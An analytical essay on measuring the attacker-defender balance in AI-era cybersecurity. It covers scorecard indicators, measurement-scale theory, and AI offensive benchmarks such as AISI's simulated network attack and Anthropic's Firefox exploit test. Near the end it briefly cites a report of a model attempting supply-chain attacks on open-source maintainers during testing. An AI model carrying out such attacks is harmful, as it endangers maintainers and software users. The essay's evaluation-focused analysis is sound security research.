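# Comparing the indicators in offense-defense scorecards for AI-era threats

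## What an offense-defense scorecard is

An offense-defense scorecard is a set of indicators read together to judge whether attackers or defenders are gaining an advantage. An indicator is a measurable quantity that serves as a sign of something that can't be measured directly, as a fever does for infection. AI has made the question more pressing in computer security because attackers can use the same model to find a flaw as the company that wants to fix it.

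### The offense-defense balance

A scorecard tries to track the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. The idea comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a country has spent $10 billion on defending its border, and its neighbor would need to spend $30 billion to break through. The balance is 3. If a new kind of missile lets the neighbor do it for $15 billion, the balance falls to 1.5, which is a shift toward offense even though attacking still costs more than defending.

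Van Evera (1998), writing in the same issue of *International Security*, offers two alternatives to cost as a measure of the offense-defense balance: the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, and the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest.

People who argue for building defensive technology need to know whether the balance is shifting toward offense or defense to judge whether existing defenses are keeping up, and whether to build more of them or something else.

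Informed people disagree about whether AI will favor attackers or defenders in computer security. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI may come to favor attackers. One reason it gives is that the strongest models are expensive to run, and a defender has to run them over everything it owns while an attacker can pick one part. Maschmeyer, in *Deception and Detection*, expects the reverse because hacking depends on creative deception, which AI models do poorly, while defense depends on recognizing patterns, which they do well. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that AI may favor defenders at well-equipped companies but not at the many organizations that run old software with few security staff. CNAS also holds that governments and developers can measure and influence the outcome, which is the practical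 reason for keeping a scorecard.

### Four families of indicator

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A patch is a correction to the software, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before it is publicly disclosed or before a fix exists. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, and it can stay dangerous for years on unpatched machines.

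Scorecard indicators fall mostly into four families. One is adoption percentages, which give the share of users, systems or organizations that have a given defense in place. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 47% of businesses had two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, up from 40% in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*.

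A benchmark score measures how many of a fixed set of tasks an AI system completes under stated conditions. A post on longform.social cites an analysis by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre of how AI models performed in a realistic simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times more steps of the attack than the best model of eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65.

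Exploit timelines measure how quickly attackers act on a newly disclosed vulnerability, usually as the time to exploit, which is the interval between disclosure and the first known exploitation. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that this interval has dropped from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations take 243 days on average to patch.

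Losses are the fourth family of indicators. Victims reported $20.877 billion of losses to the FBI for 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85% of that. The FBI lists $8.6 billion under investment scams and $435 million under data breaches, so the total mainly measures how much money criminals talk people into sending, with only a small part reflecting broken software.

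These four figures are a share of businesses, a count of steps, a number of hours and a sum of dollars, and they cover different people. Even with a single indicator, it is often unclear whether a change favors attackers or defenders. Google counted 97 zero-days in use in 2023, over 50 percent more than in 2022. Attackers may have become better at finding flaws nobody knew about. Defenders may also have closed the easier ways in, forcing attackers to rely on zero-days, or they may have detected more of the zero-days that were already being used.

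### Healey and Jain's scorecard

Healey and Jain (2025) pose the zero-day puzzle themselves in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* and try to answer it with their scorecard. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, worked on cybersecurity in the White House twice, and Tarang Jain was a master's student at Columbia. They published the scorecard in July 2025, after about a year of work with companies and government offices.

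Measuring whether defense is winning requires a definition of winning. *Is Defense Winning?*, an earlier slide version by Healey, Jain and Dab (2024), places the balance between attackers and defenders on a scale with five positions. At one end, defenders have supremacy, and attackers struggle to achieve even simple goals against poorly funded organizations. At the other end, even advanced defenders struggle to stop basic attacks. Before about 1970, the balance was near the defenders' end because computers were kept in locked rooms. Networks then shifted it far toward the attackers. Winning means shifting it back toward the defenders, and the 2025 article adds that the gains must last. The five positions are ordered, but the slides give no distances between them.

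The scorecard has three headings. Threat covers what attackers do and how their organizations fare. Vulnerability covers the systems they attack, although the 2025 article examines only software, not hardware, industrial equipment or the core of the internet. Consequence covers incidents and their costs. Under each heading, Healey and Jain list propositions about what defenders should expect to see if the advantage is shifting toward them. They then look for companies that already publish the relevant numbers every year.

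The article interprets ambiguous numbers by linking its propositions. If owners patch quickly, attackers cannot keep using the same old vulnerabilities and have to find new ones, so the turnover of vulnerabilities rises, as do the number and price of zero-days. On this reasoning, a rise in zero-days is a good sign, provided that patching has sped up and prices have risen. The article also counts a shorter time to exploit as a good sign for the same reason, which is much more debatable. A second chain of reasoning concerns the attackers' finances. Successful defense lowers profits, which drives small groups out of business, and the survivors merge into larger and more capable groups.

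These are some of the main propositions, with the evidence that Healey and Jain set against them:

| Heading | What defenders should observe if they are winning | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers turn from easy methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, to harder ones | Verizon reports this shift since 2021, and Mandiant agrees |
| Threat | Defenders find and eject intruders sooner | Mandiant's figure fell from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen |
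| Threat | Attackers depend more on zero-days | Google's share of exploited vulnerabilities rose from about 62% in 2020 to 70% in 2023 |
| Vulnerability | Software has fewer serious flaws | Of the applications Veracode scans, 52% had none of the ten best-known kinds of web flaw in 2025, up from 32% in 2020 |
| Vulnerability | Owners fix flaws faster | Cobalt's median for serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 |
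| Consequence | Fewer incidents | Cyentia counts 6.5 times more per quarter than in 2008 |
| Consequence | Smaller losses | Most measures rose; insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents fell |

The evidence under "threat" is the best of the three, because several companies with different customers report the same trend. Mandiant, Verizon, SecureWorks and IBM have all found that intruders are staying for less time, though IBM's decline is much less steep than Mandiant's. But most victims still learn of a breach from an outsider, such as the police or the attackers. For the second chain, about criminal finances, the article has little beyond reports from early 2024 of ransomware gangs struggling to recruit, and it calls such anecdotes useful but not sufficient.

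The vulnerability indicators show a large improvement, but the evidence depends more on single companies, each describing only the software or clients it sees. Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and its clients are probably more careful than most companies. Its 37-day figure seems inconsistent with the 243-day average that Healey quoted a year later.

The consequence indicators moved in the opposite direction, with only insurance payouts clearly falling. Ransomware gangs' revenue fell by 35% in 2024, but the number of victims stayed at or near record levels. Governments declared no states of emergency over cyber incidents before 2015 and have declared a growing number since. The paper found no solid data on deaths. Since 2008, the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident and small businesses twice as likely, so defenders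 may not win or lose as a single group.

Overall, the indicators for threat and vulnerability improved, but those for consequences did not. Healey and Jain planned a fuller catalog of indicators and then an annual report, but no second edition seems to have appeared. Healey's July 2026 essay does not update the indicators, and it is much more pessimistic. Healey expects AI to discover tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, faster than defenders can patch them, and reports that the number of flaws both severe and highly exploitable had already risen 36 percent in one year. If this is right, vulnerability may have begun to worsen.

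### Why the result gives no overall verdict

The article's title is a yes-or-no question. If all three headings had improved, the answer would have been yes regardless of their relative importance. But threat and vulnerability improved while consequence worsened, so the answer depends on how much weight each heading gets, and the scorecard has no rule for weighting them.

A toy calculation shows how much hangs on the missing rule. Give each heading +1 if it improved and −1 if it worsened, and give the headings weights *w*<sub>T</sub>, *w*<sub>V</sub> and *w*<sub>C</sub> that add up to 1. The 2025 result then scores

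*w*<sub>T</sub> + *w*<sub>V</sub> − *w*<sub>C</sub> = 1 − 2*w*<sub>C</sub>.

The scorecard shows defenders winning if consequence carries less than half the weight and losing if it carries more. With the same data, equal weights give a score of +1/3, while a weight of 0.6 on consequence gives −0.2. The calculation is also crude because it counts small and enormous changes equally. Accounting for size would require deciding how many days of faster detection offset a doubling of losses.

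Healey partly ranks the headings. In OODA Loop's *Countering Adversaries and How to Count It*, he describes the good news about threat, then writes that, "more importantly," consequences continue to worsen. But ranking consequence first doesn't determine whether the overall score is positive or negative. With weights of 0.4 on consequence and 0.3 on each of the other headings, the score is still positive.

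The 2025 article makes a stronger claim, that progress on threat and vulnerability matters little unless consequence also improves. Taken literally, this makes the first two worth tracking only because they affect consequence. They would be early signs, and adding them to the total would count the same benefit twice. On this reading, defenders were not yet winning in 2025 but had some reason to hope. That leaves the question of why the early signs have not led to the expected result. Healey and Jain admit that their assessment is incomplete, and they suggest that pressure on attackers eliminates the weak and leaves "fewer but fiercer predators." If they are right, some of the improvement under threat is also making consequence worse, so the two are even harder to score separately.

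The definition of winning also affects whether defenders appear to be ahead. The security veteran Rick Howard defines it as a lower probability that any organization suffers a material cyber event in a given year. The paper responds that its framework is broad enough to include his view. But Cyentia found that a typical firm was 3.7 times more likely to have an incident than in 2008. Not every incident is material, but median losses per incident had also risen. By Howard's definition, defenders were therefore losing, regardless of any change in detection times.

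### The case for relying on trends

Healey and Jain know that much of their data has problems. They respond that the project is "about public policy, not science," and that policymakers can have more confidence when sources with different data support the same conclusion. In the slides, they say more bluntly that rigor is out of reach for now and perhaps for good, but that discipline can stand in for it. This means writing down what winning would look like and then checking whether separate sources agree on the direction. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) quotes an email in which Healey writes that "trends are what matter, not specifics." Schneier, a well-known writer on security, welcomed the work, having previously had only a hand-waving answer to the question of who is winning.

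*Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (Healey, 2024) makes the fullest argument that an indicator's direction can be useful without its exact value. A central banker who sees inflation climb from 6 percent would set the same policy whether it has reached 7.6 or 7.8 percent. This is persuasive for a single proposition. Mandiant's average for how long intruders stay could fall merely because its mix of clients changed, but the clients of Verizon, SecureWorks and IBM are unlikely to have all changed in the same way at the same time. However, agreement between sources cannot remove an error they all share. Nobody records how long an intruder stayed if the intruder was never found, and Healey says that too many incidents go undetected for any exact count.

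The comparison with inflation is weaker for the three headings together. A central banker can read the direction of inflation from one curve because statisticians have already decided how much weight to give the price of bread relative to the price of rent. Healey and colleagues want a similar index for one of their indicators, the price of a changing basket of similar zero-days. For the three headings together, the 2024 essay plots its curves against intensity, which combines how often incidents happen with how much harm they do. Healey says the details of calculating intensity matter but doesn't specify them.

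## When two measurements can be compared

The weights missing from Healey and Jain's scorecard are exchange rates, such as how many dollars of extra losses a week of faster detection makes up for. An exchange rate requires the two things being compared to be commensurable, meaning that a single unit measures both, so people can trade one against the other.

The idea of incommensurability goes back to Greek mathematics. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recounts that the Pythagoreans called the side and the diagonal of a square incommensurable because no ratio of whole numbers relates their lengths. Both lengths can still be measured on the scale of real numbers, which includes irrational numbers. Aristotle later applied the idea to value and suggested that some goods are too different to be measured in any single unit, even money.

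### Comparing without a common unit

Chang distinguishes incommensurable values from incomparable ones. Two values are incommensurable when no cardinal scale (one with equal units, like a thermometer or a yardstick) measures both. Lacking a common unit doesn't by itself make two things incomparable.

Suppose a hospital detects intruders sooner, patches faster and loses less money to fraud in 2026 than in 2025. It is better protected on every count, and we can see that without knowing how many days are worth a dollar. People can also rank things by importance without measuring the gaps between them, or estimate a gap roughly. Chang cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian.

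Things can only be compared in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. One stick can be longer than another but lighter, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater without saying in what respect. "AI has helped attackers more than defenders" is incomplete in the same way. It could be true of the cost of breaking into a company and false of the money criminals make.

In Chang's usage, two things are incomparable when no positive relation, such as "better", "worse" or "equally good", holds between them in the respect that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" differently, for any pair in which neither item is better and they are not equally good. Chang's usage suits scorecards better because it allows for indicators that have no common unit but can still be ranked.

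The best-known argument that some things really are incomparable is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original legal career.
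3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equal things must also be better than the other. If two weights balance exactly, adding a gram to one side tips the scale. The extra $1,000 doesn't make one career better than the other, so the two weren't equally good to begin with. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only possible relations, the careers are incomparable. Chang rejects this last step and argues for a fourth relation, parity, in which two very different things are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

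A common reply is that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, but the comparison is too difficult for us to tell. Chang answers with an example in which you judge that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. Another reply is that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald", and *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that we can't use the argument to distinguish this vagueness from incomparability.

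The ignorance reply is much stronger for the offense-defense balance than for coffee and tea. Nobody has personal authority over what it costs to break into a bank. Attackers spend some amount whether or not anyone has recorded it, so when two indicators conflict, the most likely reason is that nobody knows how each one affects that amount. The case for real incomparability is better for questions about harm. Even after counting every outage and leak, researchers may still be unable to rank a program that prevents hospital outages against one that prevents leaks of medical records.

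### Scale types and the test of meaningfulness

Even a single indicator supports only some comparisons. From 1932 to 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

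| Scale type | What the numbers preserve | Permitted rescaling | Example in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which items belong together | Any relabeling that keeps categories apart | Type of attack |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Low, Medium, High, Critical |
| Interval | Order and differences | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Date of disclosure |
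| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Days to patch, dollars lost |

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, counts a statement as meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted rescaling. "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" passes this test because it is true in both pounds and kilograms. "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" fails because its truth depends on a unit that the sentence doesn't mention. Similarly, "the median time to patch halved" is meaningful as written, but "the median time to patch fell by 30" needs a unit, such as days.

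An ordinal severity scale gives the order of its ratings but not the distances between them. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), for example, sorts vulnerabilities into decisions of rising urgency, which in the US government's version are Track, Track\*, Attend and Act. To compare SSVC with numerical systems, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, coded the four decisions as 2, 5, 8 and 10, numbers they acknowledge are a heuristic. On this coding, moving a flaw from Act down to Attend is an improvement of 2 points, and moving one from Track\* down to Track is an improvement of 3. Coding the decisions as 1, 2, 4 and 8 would keep the same order but make the first improvement worth 4 points and the second only 1. Since an ordinal scale permits both codings, it can't be used to determine which improvement is larger. It can still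 be used to check whether more flaws are rated Act this year than last year, because the answer is the same on any coding.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the dominant standard for rating severity, looks more like a ruler. It gives scores from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists the bands that turn the scores into words: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. But the scores start out as categories. An analyst answers questions such as whether the attack works over a network or needs physical access, the standard assigns a number to each answer, and a formula combines the numbers. In version 3, part of the formula is

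exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.

NIST (2022), the US standards institute, describes CVSS as based on expert opinion, and nobody derived the scores by measuring damage. NIST also notes that people have questioned the equation's design because it has unintuitive features that the specification doesn't justify. A flaw scored 8.0 is probably worse than one scored 4.0, but the scores don't show that it is twice as bad.

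Even the order of severity ratings is uncertain near the boundaries between categories. *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the designers of CVSS intended scores to be accurate to within half a point. CERT/CC calculates that, if errors follow a normal curve, a flaw scored 8.9 has a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. It therefore keeps the inputs and outputs of its own method as categories and avoids unjustified arithmetic.

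Researchers have long disputed how strictly to apply such rules. Stevens thought that outlawing averages of ordinal data "would probably serve no good purpose", since such averages often lead to fruitful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to software designers using his scale types as a guide to statistics.

Mayo-Wilson, in *Measured Inference*, takes a middle position that I think fits scorecards best.

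Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a chief executive who asks employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's harassment policies from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2 and women 2.1. The executive may compute these averages and conclude that the two sets of answers differ. To conclude that men and women differ in their attitudes, or in how likely they are to quit, the executive needs a further assumption about how the answers relate to the attitudes. The arithmetic can mislead only when someone uses it to draw a conclusion about something the survey didn't measure, and a scorecard uses every one of its indicators to draw that kind of conclusion.

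### Eighty to ninety-five, thirty to sixty

Percentages can be hard to compare too, even though they look far easier to compare than severity ratings. In an invented example, the share of systems with a certain defense rises from 80% to 95% over one year, while the best AI system's score on a test of writing exploits rises from 30% to 60%. The problem is how to tell which side gained more.

| Way of measuring the change | Defense (80% to 95%) | Offense (30% to 60%) | Larger gain |
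|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 30 | Offense |
| Ratio of the shares | 1.19 times | 2 times | Offense |
| Odds | 4.75 times | 3.5 times | Defense |
| Remaining gap | Cut by a factor of 4 | Cut by a factor of 1.75 | Defense |

The odds are the share that has something divided by the share that lacks it. For the defense, the odds rise from 80/20, or 4, to 95/5, or 19. For the AI system, they rise from 30/70, or about 0.43, to 60/40, or 1.5. The remaining gap is the share that still lacks it. This gap shrinks from 20% to 5% for the defense and from 70% to 40% for the AI system.

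All four rows are correct, and nothing in the data favors one of them. Stevens's scale types don't favor one either, because a share of systems is one count divided by another and so has no unit to choose. Suppes says the same of probability, which can't be rescaled. Every row therefore passes the test of meaningfulness as a statement about shares, and the rows conflict only when someone reads them as statements about the offense-defense balance.

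Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with memory. Mayo-Wilson retells a 1978 argument by Geoffrey Loftus in which two groups of people see five letters and try to recall them after a short and a longer delay. One group's recall rate falls by about 25 percentage points and the other's by about 8. The first group may not be forgetting faster, because recall is only a sign of memory strength, and where recall is already high, a large loss of memory may hardly show. Mayo-Wilson draws a curve linking recall to memory strength on which strength falls by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second. Loftus proved that the larger drop in recall does mean faster forgetting if recall is a linear function of memory strength, so that each point of recall stands for the same amount of memory everywhere on the scale.

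For the security example, the missing link might look like this. Suppose that attackers pick systems at random, that the AI score *s* is the chance that an attack works on an unprotected system, and that the defense stops a fraction *e* of the attacks that would otherwise work on a protected one. If a share *a* of systems has the defense, the chance that an attack succeeds is

*s* × (1 − *e* × *a*).

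If the defense is perfect (*e* = 1), the chance falls from 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% to 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. If it stops only half of the attacks, the chance rises from 18% to 31.5%. Defenders are better off only if the defense stops more than about 91% of attacks (*e* > 10/11), and neither indicator measures the share it stops.

The result also depends on how attackers choose their targets. If they can see which systems lack the defense and attack only those, their chance of success doubles from 30% to 60%, however good the defense is, as long as some systems remain unprotected. None of the table's four rows gives the right comparison in general. With a perfect defense and random targets, the right calculation compares the remaining gap for defense (cut by a factor of 4) with the ratio for offense (2 times), a combination of two rows that few people would have picked in advance.

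### Why a shared unit is not enough

Both indicators in the example are percentages, but one is a percentage of systems and the other a percentage of test tasks. Two figures in the same unit are directly comparable only if they also describe the same population, event, conditions and period.

Two figures can seem to contradict each other because they come from different populations. Cobalt reports 37 days to fix serious flaws, while Healey reports 243 days to patch. Both may be right, since Cobalt's clients are not typical companies and its figure is a median, which the slowest cases don't pull up as they would an average.

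Healey's 243 days to patch also appears alongside a time to exploit of three hours. Time to exploit ends at the first known attack on anyone, while time to patch ends when an organization installs the fix. The difference of about 243 days is therefore not how long a typical organization is exposed to attack, since many organizations will patch before any attacker reaches them.

To be comparable, two measurements should use the same version of a scoring system. Hellsten and colleagues reconstructed the network involved in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and compared scoring systems on the flaws in its software. For 113 flaws, they had scores from both version 2 and version 3 of CVSS. The average severity was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3, and one flaw's score differed by 5.7 points. A scorecard that switched from version 2 to version 3 between two years would have shown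 average severity rising even though the flaws were unchanged. The average exploitability subscore fell from 8.26 to 2.89, largely because version 3 uses a shorter scale for it.

Matching averages can also mislead. IronMiner, Lockheed Martin's own rating system, and CVSS version 3 both averaged 7.55 on these flaws, but IronMiner rates how likely attackers are to be using a flaw, while CVSS rates how severe it is.

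The length of the period can change a figure more than any real trend does. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Hellsten and colleagues extended its estimates to a year with the formula

*P*<sub>365</sub> = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>30</sub>)<sup>365/30</sup>,

which treats the year as about twelve repetitions of the same month. The median probability rose from 0.03 to 0.35. Someone who compared a monthly figure from one source with a yearly figure from another would see a tenfold difference in danger between identical flaws. The formula can correct for this only roughly, because it assumes that a flaw's monthly risk stays constant, which the paper itself calls naive. An earlier study that it cites found that an average of 677 vulnerabilities changed their EPSS score every day.

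### What a conversion must supply

Converting indicators into a common unit starts with naming the quantity they are all supposed to affect, such as the cost of a successful attack, an attacker's probability of success or the expected loss. This quantity is a numerical version of Chang's covering consideration. Each indicator then needs an estimate of how much the quantity changes when the indicator changes, for the same population and period. The estimate can rest on a causal relationship, like the formula with *e* and *a* above, or on a regularity that researchers have observed often enough to trust. It also has to hold over the range in question, since going from 80% to 95% adoption may have a very different effect from going from 5% to 20%.

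EPSS is a modest example of such a link. Its developers train a model on information about each flaw, including whether exploit code is public, and on records of attacks detected by sensors. The model converts this mixture into a single probability that the flaw will be exploited within 30 days, and anyone with attack records can check the forecasts. The results are mixed. According to Hellsten and colleagues, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found that only 19.9% of the flaws that attackers later exploited had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5. This doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong, because a thousand flaws with a 3% chance each should yield about thirty exploited ones, all with low scores. But such evidence can count for or against a conversion.

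A table of equivalents is a much weaker basis for comparison. Hellsten and colleagues put the decision Attend in the same row as CVSS scores of 7.0 to 8.9 and EPSS probabilities of 0.30 to 0.70. For the 113 flaws they studied, the median CVSS version 3 score was 7.5, which falls in the Attend row, but the median EPSS probability was 0.03, which falls in the row for Track, the least urgent decision. They warn that the table is an approximate alignment, not a rigorous conversion.

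Some conclusions don't require a full conversion. Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a cross-country race in which officials record only the finishing order, so the runners' times and the gaps between them are unknown. If every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the first team's average time must still be faster. Similarly, a scorecard can support a verdict if every indicator favors defenders and each is known to move in the same direction as the offense-defense balance.

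When nobody has established a link between two measurements, people can still choose an exchange rate. Chang notes that Aristotle, despite doubting that money could measure all value, thought an agreed currency might do for practical purposes. A government could decide that one point of adoption offsets two points of exploit score, which would make the invented example an exact tie. If one point offset three, defenders would be ahead. Since either rate would reflect the government's priorities, it would not be evidence that attacks had become harder.

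## What adoption percentages and benchmark scores measure

In the hypothetical comparison, the defense adoption rate stood for the chance that a target has the defense, and the AI exploit score stood for the chance that an attack works. Published adoption percentages and benchmark scores are less directly related to real attacks.

### What an adoption percentage counts

An adoption percentage can be a share of organizations, people, accounts or machines. The UK government's latest survey counts organizations, so a firm with ten employees affects its 47% figure for two-factor authentication as much as a firm with ten thousand. Suppose a country has 90 businesses with 10 employees each and 10 businesses with 1,000 each. If all the large ones and 37 of the small ones use two-factor authentication, then 47% of businesses use it, but those businesses employ 95% of the workforce.

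Counting machines is harder because someone has to know which machines exist. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a severe flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, and its staff finished patching within days. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recounts that they missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers used that application two months later to take records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had not compiled an accurate inventory of its systems, which an audit had called for years earlier. Machines missing from the inventory aren't counted in the denominator, so Equifax could have honestly reported patching 100% of its known systems.

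Adoption percentages can also count businesses that have a defense but don't enforce it everywhere. For example, a business that requires two-factor authentication for email but exempts an old payroll system can truthfully say in a survey that it requires two-factor authentication.

### How well the defense works

Multi-factor authentication is one of the few defenses whose effect researchers have measured at scale. Meyer, Burt and Romero (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts that showed suspicious activity. They estimate that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The share of the risk that remains is therefore nearly twice as large for accounts with leaked passwords (1.44% against 0.78%). Dedicated authentication apps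 worked better than codes sent by text message.

These estimates may be somewhat too high. The study compared existing accounts instead of assigning the defense at random, and people who turn it on may be more careful in other ways. The researchers also worked for Microsoft, which sells the login system they studied. But the effect is so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion that the defense works well against people trying to log in as someone else.

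An effectiveness figure applies only to the kind of attack that researchers measured it against. Putting this result into the formula *s* × (1 − *e* × *a*), with *e* at 99.22%, would lower the chance of a successful attack in the invented example from 6.2% to 3.4%. That calculation would mislead here because the example's *s* was a score for writing exploits, and an exploit for flawed software often bypasses the login page. The effectiveness figure may also overstate the protection a whole organization gets, since attackers who can no longer use stolen passwords can try something else.

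### Who is in the other five percent

Suppose there are 1,000 businesses, a defense works perfectly, and attacks on unprotected businesses always succeed. When adoption rises from 80% to 95%, the number of unprotected businesses falls from 200 to 50. The number of victims depends on how many businesses attackers can attack and whether they can tell which ones are unprotected.

| Attacks per year | Choice of target | Victims at 80% adoption | Victims at 95% adoption |
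|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Random | 8 | 2 |
| 40 | Unprotected only | 40 | 40 |
| 400 | Random | 80 | 20 |
| 400 | Unprotected only | 200 | 50 |

In the second row, the extra adoption doesn't change the total because attackers can manage only 40 attacks and still have 50 easy targets. The businesses that adopted the defense are safer, but the attacks have moved to other businesses. In the last row, adoption reduces the total again because there are fewer easy targets than attacks the attackers could manage, but they hit every business that still lacks the defense.

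AI could move the world toward the lower rows of this table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that a shortage of skilled people, rather than of vulnerable targets, has limited attacks so far. It says many "trailing-edge" organizations, those that lag behind on security, have bet fairly reasonably that nobody will bother to attack them. In the UK figures it cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had trained staff in security in the past year. AI makes the bet riskier because it lowers the cost of each additional attack by replacing human labor, and finds weak targets faster by combing through scans of the internet. In the toy model, the number of victims rises from 8 to 50 when adoption improves from 80% to 95% but attacks go from 40 random ones to 400 well-aimed ones.

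Some attacks don't need a search. In 2017, the WannaCry malware spread from machine to machine on its own and infected hundreds of thousands of computers, two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

The same problem occurs inside a single organization. If 95% of its machines have a defense and an intruder tries 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one unprotected machine is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With 100 tries it is over 99%.

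Adoption is also rising among organizations that lag behind. Among UK micro businesses, use of two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in a year, a slightly larger increase than for businesses as a whole. To show whether this continues, a scorecard would have to report adoption by small organizations separately from the national average.

### What a benchmark score depends on

Early tests of AI hacking mostly used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they rarely included the monitoring that real defenders use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore began building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks.

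A model's score can range from 0% to 100% depending on the choice of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones, 39% of Hard ones and none of the Elite ones in a test on real software and hardware. It would score 33% on an equal mix of the four levels. The model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't reliably order the tasks by how hard they are for an AI. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the same model scored 100% on the public ExploitBench.

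A benchmark score also depends on what counts as a success. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so its score is 30% by finished attacks and 69% by steps.

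Anthropic's Firefox test shows how much a score can depend on a few tasks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from those flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document published with the model, the model had five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, 250 in all. It had to make Firefox's JavaScript engine read a secret and copy it to another place, which requires running code that a web page cannot normally run. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines code that has gone wrong, and other layers of protection.

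Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4% of attempts, according to *Section 3*, an online edition of the card's chapter on security. But almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crash the attempt started from. When Anthropic reran the test without the crashes caused by those two bugs, the rate of full control fell to 4.4%. The combined rate of full or partial control barely changed, from 84.0% to 85.2%.

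So 72.4% is closer to the chance that the model finds and exploits the best flaw in a large set than to the chance that it can exploit a typical Firefox flaw. That is still useful to an attacker, who needs only one flaw. The second run is encouraging for defenders because fixing two bugs would have prevented about 94% of the full successes. Across the whole exercise, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

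Removing the two bugs raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, from 4.4% to 12.0%. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had identified the two bugs as promising but wasted its attempts on them because it lacked the skill to succeed, and that it explored other targets once they were gone.

A benchmark also stops being informative once models solve all of it. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and the model solved each one in all ten trials. Unlike 100% adoption, which means that everyone in the population has the defense, a benchmark score of 100% means only that the test has no harder tasks.

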